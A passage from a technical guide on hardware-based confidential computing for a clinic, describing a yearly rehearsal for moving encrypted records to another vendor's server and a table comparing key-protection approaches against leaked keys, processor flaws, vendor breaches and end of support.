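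The clinic should then rehearse a move, perhaps once a year:

1. Start the program on another vendor's server, using a copy of the encrypted records.
2. Give the verifier the new vendor's root certificate, the expected measurements and the minimum firmware versions.
3. Release a key for some test records and compare the drug warnings with those from the old server.
4. Block the old server and its vendor's services for a day, and see what stops working.

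The last step is the most likely to uncover a forgotten dependency, such as a key service that can only read Intel's tokens. Intel's status data usually expires after 30 days, so the clinic should be able to complete a real move within that time. The rehearsal requires staff time, a few days' rent on a second server and the upkeep of two builds of the program. For a small clinic, this is probably better value than any of the cryptographic designs, though it will not recover records that someone has already stolen.

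### The approaches compared

| Approach | Leaked device key | Flaw in a processor generation | Breach at the vendor | End of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key split three ways, all shares needed | Protects the stored key | Protects the stored key, unless the other vendors share the flaw | Protects the stored key | Makes loss of access more likely |
| Key split three ways, any two enough | Protects the stored key | Protects the stored key, unless a second vendor shares the flaw | Protects the stored key | Other two vendors can restore the key |
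| Threshold key service spread evenly over three vendors | Protects the master secret, but an impostor may obtain a program's keys | Same, until the service excludes the generation | Same, until the service excludes the vendor | Keeps working if one vendor leaves |
| Key rotation and small holdings | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | No help |
| Ownership endorsement or witnesses | Stops keys from unlisted machines | Stops outsiders with their own chips, but not a listed operator | No help if the attacker can certify false keys | No help |
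| Data center execution assurance | Attacker also needs matching TPM evidence | Detects some changes to the host's software | Attacker also needs matching TPM evidence | No help |
| Open or owner-controlled root | Little help, unless probing destroys the key | Easier for outsiders to find, but no easier to fix in silicon | Helps if the vendor keeps no usable secret | Others may be able to maintain the firmware |
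| Exit preparation | Shortens the exposure once somebody notices | Lets the clinic move to other chips | Lets the clinic move once the breach is known | Covers it, if the clinic moves in time |
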